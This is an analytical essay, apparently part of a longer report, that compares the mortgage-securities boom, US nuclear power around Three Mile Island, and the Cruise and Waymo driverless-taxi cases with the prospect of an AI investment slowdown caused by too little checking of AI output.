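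The two booms also weren't independent, because the first one's success helped persuade investors that the second was safe. Similarly, AI investors have read about the dotcom crash and may behave differently because of it.

People also tend to choose famous cases, and crashes are more famous than booms that faded quietly or paid off. Pástor and Veronesi's simulations also show the opposite omission, because historians seldom study the many promising technologies that never came into wide use.

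A shortage of people to check the technology's output is not known to have contributed to the British railway crash, the American railway crash of the 1850s or the telecoms bust. But three cases are too few to show that such shortages rarely cause technology crashes. If they caused a quarter of them, a random sample of three crashes would include no examples 42% of the time (0.75³). If they caused 60%, the chance would still be 6%.

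## Past cases in which checking, liability or safety fears held a boom back

American mortgage securities, nuclear power and driverless cars all needed people to confirm that they were safe or sound. In that respect they resemble the AI boom more than railways or telecoms did. Because these cases were chosen for that resemblance, they can show how a failure of checking unfolds, but not how often one ends a boom.

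### Mortgage securities, 2002–2008

To make a mortgage security, a bank buys thousands of home loans and sells investors the right to the borrowers' payments. It divides these payments into layers. Investors in the top layer are paid first, so rating agencies usually gave that layer their highest grade, AAA. Banks also bundled lower layers from many mortgage securities into new securities called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which were rated separately.

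Loan reviewers read borrowers' files before a bank bought a pool of loans. Rating agency analysts then graded the securities the bank built from the pool. After a ten-month examination of Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2008) reported that some had struggled with the growing number and complexity of deals since 2002. Its chairman said that when the agencies were short of staff, "they often cut corners". In 2006 Moody's gave an AAA rating to 9,029 mortgage securities, or more than 30 every working day, according to HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*.

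*Statement of Richard Michalek* (2010) describes how Moody's, where Michalek had been a lawyer, checked deals. One analyst tested the bank's financial model, and a lawyer confirmed that the contract matched it. Ten lines in the bank's summary could become 10 to 15 pages of legal text, and a misplaced decimal could change what investors received. The process used to take four to eight weeks for common types of deal, but it became much shorter as banks issued series of near-identical deals. In Michalek's last two years at Moody's, more and more deals had only one analyst.

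The agencies could have afforded more analysts. The three largest doubled their combined yearly revenue to over $6 billion between 2002 and 2007, according to *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010), which summarised a Senate investigation. But the banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a slow or strict agency risked losing business to a competitor. The shortage of analysts therefore made the checks worse without reducing the number of securities.

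### Loans that failed the check

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, obtained results from Clayton Holdings, a large loan-review company. Clayton reviewed about 911,000 loans between January 2006 and June 2007.

| Bank buying the loans | Share of reviewed loans that failed | Share of failed loans the bank accepted anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | 42% | 31% |
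| Deutsche Bank | 35% | 50% |
| JP Morgan | 27% | 51% |
| UBS | 20% | 33% |
| All banks in the sample | 28% | 39% |

Clayton's clients usually had it review only 10–20% of a pool, according to *Testimony of Vicki Beal* (Beal, 2010), a statement by a Clayton executive. In a pool of 1,000 loans, a 10% sample would contain 100. At the average rates, 28 of these would fail, and the bank would accept 11 of them and send back 17. If the 900 unreviewed loans were equally bad, another 252 would fail a review. The bank would end up with 983 loans, 27% of them below standard, compared with 28% without any review.

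Refusing all 28 failed loans would have lowered that share only to 26%. Buying them did less damage than buying the other 900 after seeing the sample results. Some banks deliberately sampled the loans they thought most likely to fail, so the unsampled loans may have been better than this calculation assumes.

A loan that failed the check wasn't always a bad one. Beal explained that the faults ranged from a missing appraisal to a credit score of 640 where the lender required 650. A loan that passed had only met the lender's own standards, which were falling.

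Some lenders put rejected loans into their next pool. Fremont, a subprime lender (one that lent to people with poor credit records), resubmitted a loan until buyers had rejected it three times. If a bank checked 10% of the loans in each pool and accepted 39% of those that failed, a bad loan had about a 6% chance of rejection each time. A loan that had already been rejected once therefore had about a 1 in 270 chance of being rejected from both of the next two pools.

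A lack of reviewers doesn't explain these results well. Banks chose the sample sizes and paid Clayton per loan, so they could have ordered more reviews. The commission heard that lenders had enough bargaining power to insist on small samples. Clayton's former president, Keith Johnson, thought banks accepted loans that had failed review to stop lenders from selling to a competitor. Johnson also offered Clayton's findings to the rating agencies, which turned them down, presumably because lower ratings would have lost them business.

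More analysts might not have prevented the bad ratings either, because the agencies' models relied on the history of traditional loans, of which 1–2% defaulted, and had little data on the riskier kinds that were replacing them. In July 2006 Standard & Poor's adopted a model that predicted far more defaults, but didn't use it to retest securities it had already rated.

### How the mortgage losses arrived

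Rising house prices hid the faults for years, because a borrower who couldn't afford the payments could take out a new loan against the house's higher value. When prices stopped rising, many borrowers fell behind. In July 2007 Moody's and Standard & Poor's downgraded hundreds of subprime securities within days of each other. Levin reported that by April 2010 the agencies had cut to junk 93% of the AAA subprime securities issued in 2006 and 91% of those issued in 2007.

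Investigators disagreed about what set off the crisis. A Senate panel called the mass downgrades its "immediate trigger", according to Insurance Journal (2011). The inquiry commission put the collapse of the housing bubble first, in conclusions that the National Credit Union Administration (2015) reprinted in a court filing. Both can be right, because falling house prices made the loans go bad and the downgrades forced investors to respond. Some pension funds could not hold junk securities, and banks needed more capital against them.

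The number of new mortgages peaked in 2003, stayed high into 2007 and returned to its historical level by 2008, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Mortgage Crisis* (2010). The agencies' workload had been growing since 2002, so about five years passed between the first signs of strain and the crash.

The mortgage boom contradicts the first step of the hypothesis, in which too little checking capacity holds an industry back. Banks and investors went ahead without enough checking, as many companies now do when they use AI output without reading it. But the case strongly supports the third step, because when investors learned that the checks had been poor, they stopped buying almost immediately, and sound borrowers lost access to credit along with unsound ones.

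Losses from faulty AI output would reach lenders less directly than losses from bad mortgages did. A bad mortgage reduced the income of a security that banks had often bought with borrowed money. Some investment banks had only $1 of capital for every $40 of assets, so a fall of less than 3% in the value of those assets could ruin them. A bad AI contract hurts the company that signed it, and a data-centre lender loses money only if many such companies stop buying AI. The mortgages also all depended on house prices. Errors in AI output would need a similar common cause to produce losses everywhere in the same few months.

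### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

American utilities ordered an average of 23 nuclear reactors a year between 1965 and 1973. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, forecast at least 825 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, or more than 800 large reactors. The country never had much more than 100 gigawatts.

Orders for nuclear reactors collapsed years before 28 March 1979, when part of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. People often date the end of the nuclear boom from that accident. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, fewer than 30 in 1974, four in 1975 and two in 1978. They had also cancelled dozens of earlier orders. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* already called the industry's history a "rags-to-riches-to-rags story", and its cost data went up only to 1976.

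Slower growth in electricity demand best explains the timing. Demand had been growing by about 7% a year. At that rate, a utility with 10 gigawatts of capacity would need almost 10 more within a decade. If growth fell to 2%, it would need only 2.2 more, so it could cancel over three-quarters of its planned expansion even though its customers used more electricity every year. This is the same accelerator effect that threatens AI chip orders.

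In *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, examined why utilities were dropping projects. It lists the slowdown in demand first, followed by difficulty in raising money, a slow and uncoordinated regulatory system, doubts about the future of nuclear power, and construction problems, including a shortage of skilled workers. Reactor safety rules cannot explain why utilities also cancelled and delayed coal-fired plants. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear plant cancellations* (1983) also attributes the cancellations to a mixture of demand, finance and regulation.

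### Safety rules and interest rates

Slow permit reviews are a poor explanation for the fall in nuclear plant orders, because reviews were getting faster when orders began to collapse. By 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission had cut the time it took to decide on a construction permit to 19 months, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

Safety rules did more harm to the industry's finances after construction had begun. When the regulator changed a requirement, builders might have to redesign pipes or replace cables they had already installed. The resulting delays were expensive because utilities paid interest on a plant for years before it earned anything. The table shows the cost, including interest, of a reactor that needs $1 billion of construction work, spread evenly over the years it takes to build.

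| Time to build | At 7% interest | At 12% interest |
|---|---|---|
| Six years | $1.19 billion | $1.35 billion |
| Twelve years | $1.49 billion | $2.01 billion |

The longer schedule alone adds $300 million, and the higher interest rate alone adds $160 million. Together they add $820 million. The remaining $360 million arises only because the utility pays the higher rate for twice as long, so it can't be attributed to safety rules or interest rates alone. This example attributes the whole delay to safety rules, but real projects also ran late because of poor management, and some utilities deliberately slowed construction when they no longer needed the electricity.

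The accident made a recovery much harder. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no new operating licences for almost a year, then required expensive changes at existing and unfinished plants. By 1983 utilities had delayed or cancelled 100 reactors, nearly 45% of the nuclear capacity they had ordered, and had spent about $10 billion on the cancelled projects, according to Power Magazine's *The Big Picture*. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment later said that no electric utility "would seriously consider" nuclear power.

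Fear of an accident stopped one project, the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island. After the Three Mile Island accident, every nuclear plant needed an emergency plan for the surrounding area. The county government refused to take part because it decided that nobody could evacuate Long Island safely, and New York State supported it. More inspectors would not have resolved this objection, because it was about evacuation routes. The utility finished the reactor at a cost of about $6 billion, but agreed in 1989 to close it before it had supplied electricity commercially.

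No company began building a new reactor in the United States between 1977 and 2013. In *Nuclear Power in the USA*, the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, calls the Three Mile Island accident a major setback but attributes the gap largely to cheaper gas and the delays of the 1970s and 1980s.

### Liability and debt in the nuclear industry

Fear of lawsuits could have prevented the nuclear power boom. Private insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage from an accident, and manufacturers were unwilling to risk the rest. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the industry's total liability to $560 million per accident and had the government cover most of it. The limit removed this obstacle by leaving the public with the risk of any damage above that amount.

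Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for the Three Mile Island accident. The clean-up cost about $1 billion, and the owner also lost the use of a reactor that had been in commercial service for only three months. Damages were therefore a small part of what the accident cost the nuclear industry, and they could also be a small part of what an accident would cost an AI developer.

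The worst financial failure of the period had little to do with safety. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities in Washington State, had sold bonds to build two reactors. Local utilities had promised to pay for the reactors whether or not they ever produced electricity, as in the hyperscalers' take-or-pay contracts. Costs rose sharply, demand forecasts fell, and the group abandoned both reactors in 1982. The next year the state's highest court ruled that the local utilities had never had the legal power to make the promise, so lenders lost much of the protection they thought they had. The group defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal default in American history.

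The history of nuclear power suggests that safety requirements can raise costs and that a precautionary pullback can last for decades. It contradicts the idea that an accident or a shortage of reviewers must have started the decline. The timing also differs, because Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026 while AI companies were still increasing their orders, whereas the Three Mile Island accident happened when the nuclear industry had almost no orders.

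The comparison between nuclear power and AI has other limits. A reactor took six to twelve years to build and could not open without a federal licence, while a developer can release an AI model without one. Utilities could burn coal instead of uranium and sell the same electricity at a similar price, but a company that gives up AI has to go back to paying people for the work, which may cost far more. A half-built reactor was worth almost nothing to anyone else, whereas the unused fibre left by the telecoms bust had some value to other buyers, as does a data centre whose tenant has left.

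### Cruise and Waymo

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the accident as a side collision and began pulling the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise employees played a video of the accident for officials but did not tell them about the dragging. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later. Over the next two months, it recalled 950 cars, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. In 2024, it admitted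 filing a false report with federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

GM stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. It blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service, rather than the accident. This may be partly true. Ford and Volkswagen had closed their own driverless-car company, Argo AI, in 2022 without any comparable accident, because profits looked too far away. But without its permits, Cruise lost a year in which it could have been winning customers, and this must have made GM's decision easier.

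Human oversight was also expensive for Cruise. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that the company had about 1.5 operations workers for every car, who had to help the cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. A driverless taxi cannot save much on labour if it needs more staff than an ordinary one. The business works only if one person can look after many cars. Similarly, AI agents are more profitable if one reviewer can handle the output of many.

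Alphabet's Waymo kept its permits and was providing about 100,000 paid rides a week by August 2024, less than a year after Cruise's suspension. It raised $5.6 billion that October. Fortune reported that Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week by November 2026.

On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time in 2026 but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

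California restricted one use of Waymo's cars, whereas it had taken all of Cruise's driverless cars off the road. Waymo had much more evidence. Its own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Cruise had driven only about five million driverless miles by the time of its accident. But even Waymo's record is too short for a precise comparison of deaths. There are between one and 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads, so human drivers would have had only about three or four over the same distance.

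The Cruise case supports the second step of the hypothesis for a single company, because a safety failure cut off its revenue and its owner gave up on it. The case also shows that such a failure need not bring down the whole industry. It is a weak test of what happens in a boom, because investors' enthusiasm for driverless cars had faded before the accident. A car crash is also easier to notice than a missing clause in an AI-drafted contract, which may go undetected for years. Regulators could act against Cruise within weeks because they knew what had happened, who was responsible and which permit to suspend.

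### When a failure spreads to other companies

| | Cruise accident, 2023 | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Mortgage downgrades, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What competitors had in common | Similar service, separate software | Similar reactors, one federal regulator | Similar loans, the same rating methods |
| Whether outsiders could tell safe from unsafe | Fairly well, from each company's driving record | Only partly, since serious accidents were so rare | Hardly at all |
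| Effect on competitors | Waymo kept growing | A licensing pause and new costs for all | Almost nobody could sell subprime securities |

Whether a failure hurts the rest of an industry seems to depend more on whether outsiders can tell companies apart than on how shocking the failure was. Investors in 2007 could not easily find out which mortgage securities contained the worst loans, so they avoided them all. California could suspend Cruise and leave Waymo alone because the two companies used different software and reported their accidents separately.

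AI falls somewhere between these cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build separate models, and a customer who loses confidence in one can often switch to another within days. The Hugging Face incident did not drive customers away even from OpenAI. But the most accurate models tend to make similar mistakes, and few customers can measure how often any model is wrong. If a model caused heavy losses through errors that reviewers had missed for years, other developers would struggle to prove that their own models' output was free of the same errors.

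Regulation could help or harm AI developers. Under the law Amodei has proposed, a single decision by the testers could delay every developer at once, as the nuclear licensing pause did in 1979. But the testers would also produce a separate safety record for each model, which could let a regulator stop one developer without stopping the rest.

Demand matters too. Three Mile Island did lasting damage partly because utilities already had more reactors on order than they needed, while passengers kept using Waymo. Demand for AI computing exceeded supply in autumn 2026, which is closer to Waymo's position. But investors were also eager to buy mortgage securities until July 2007, relying on ratings from analysts who had never looked at the loans.
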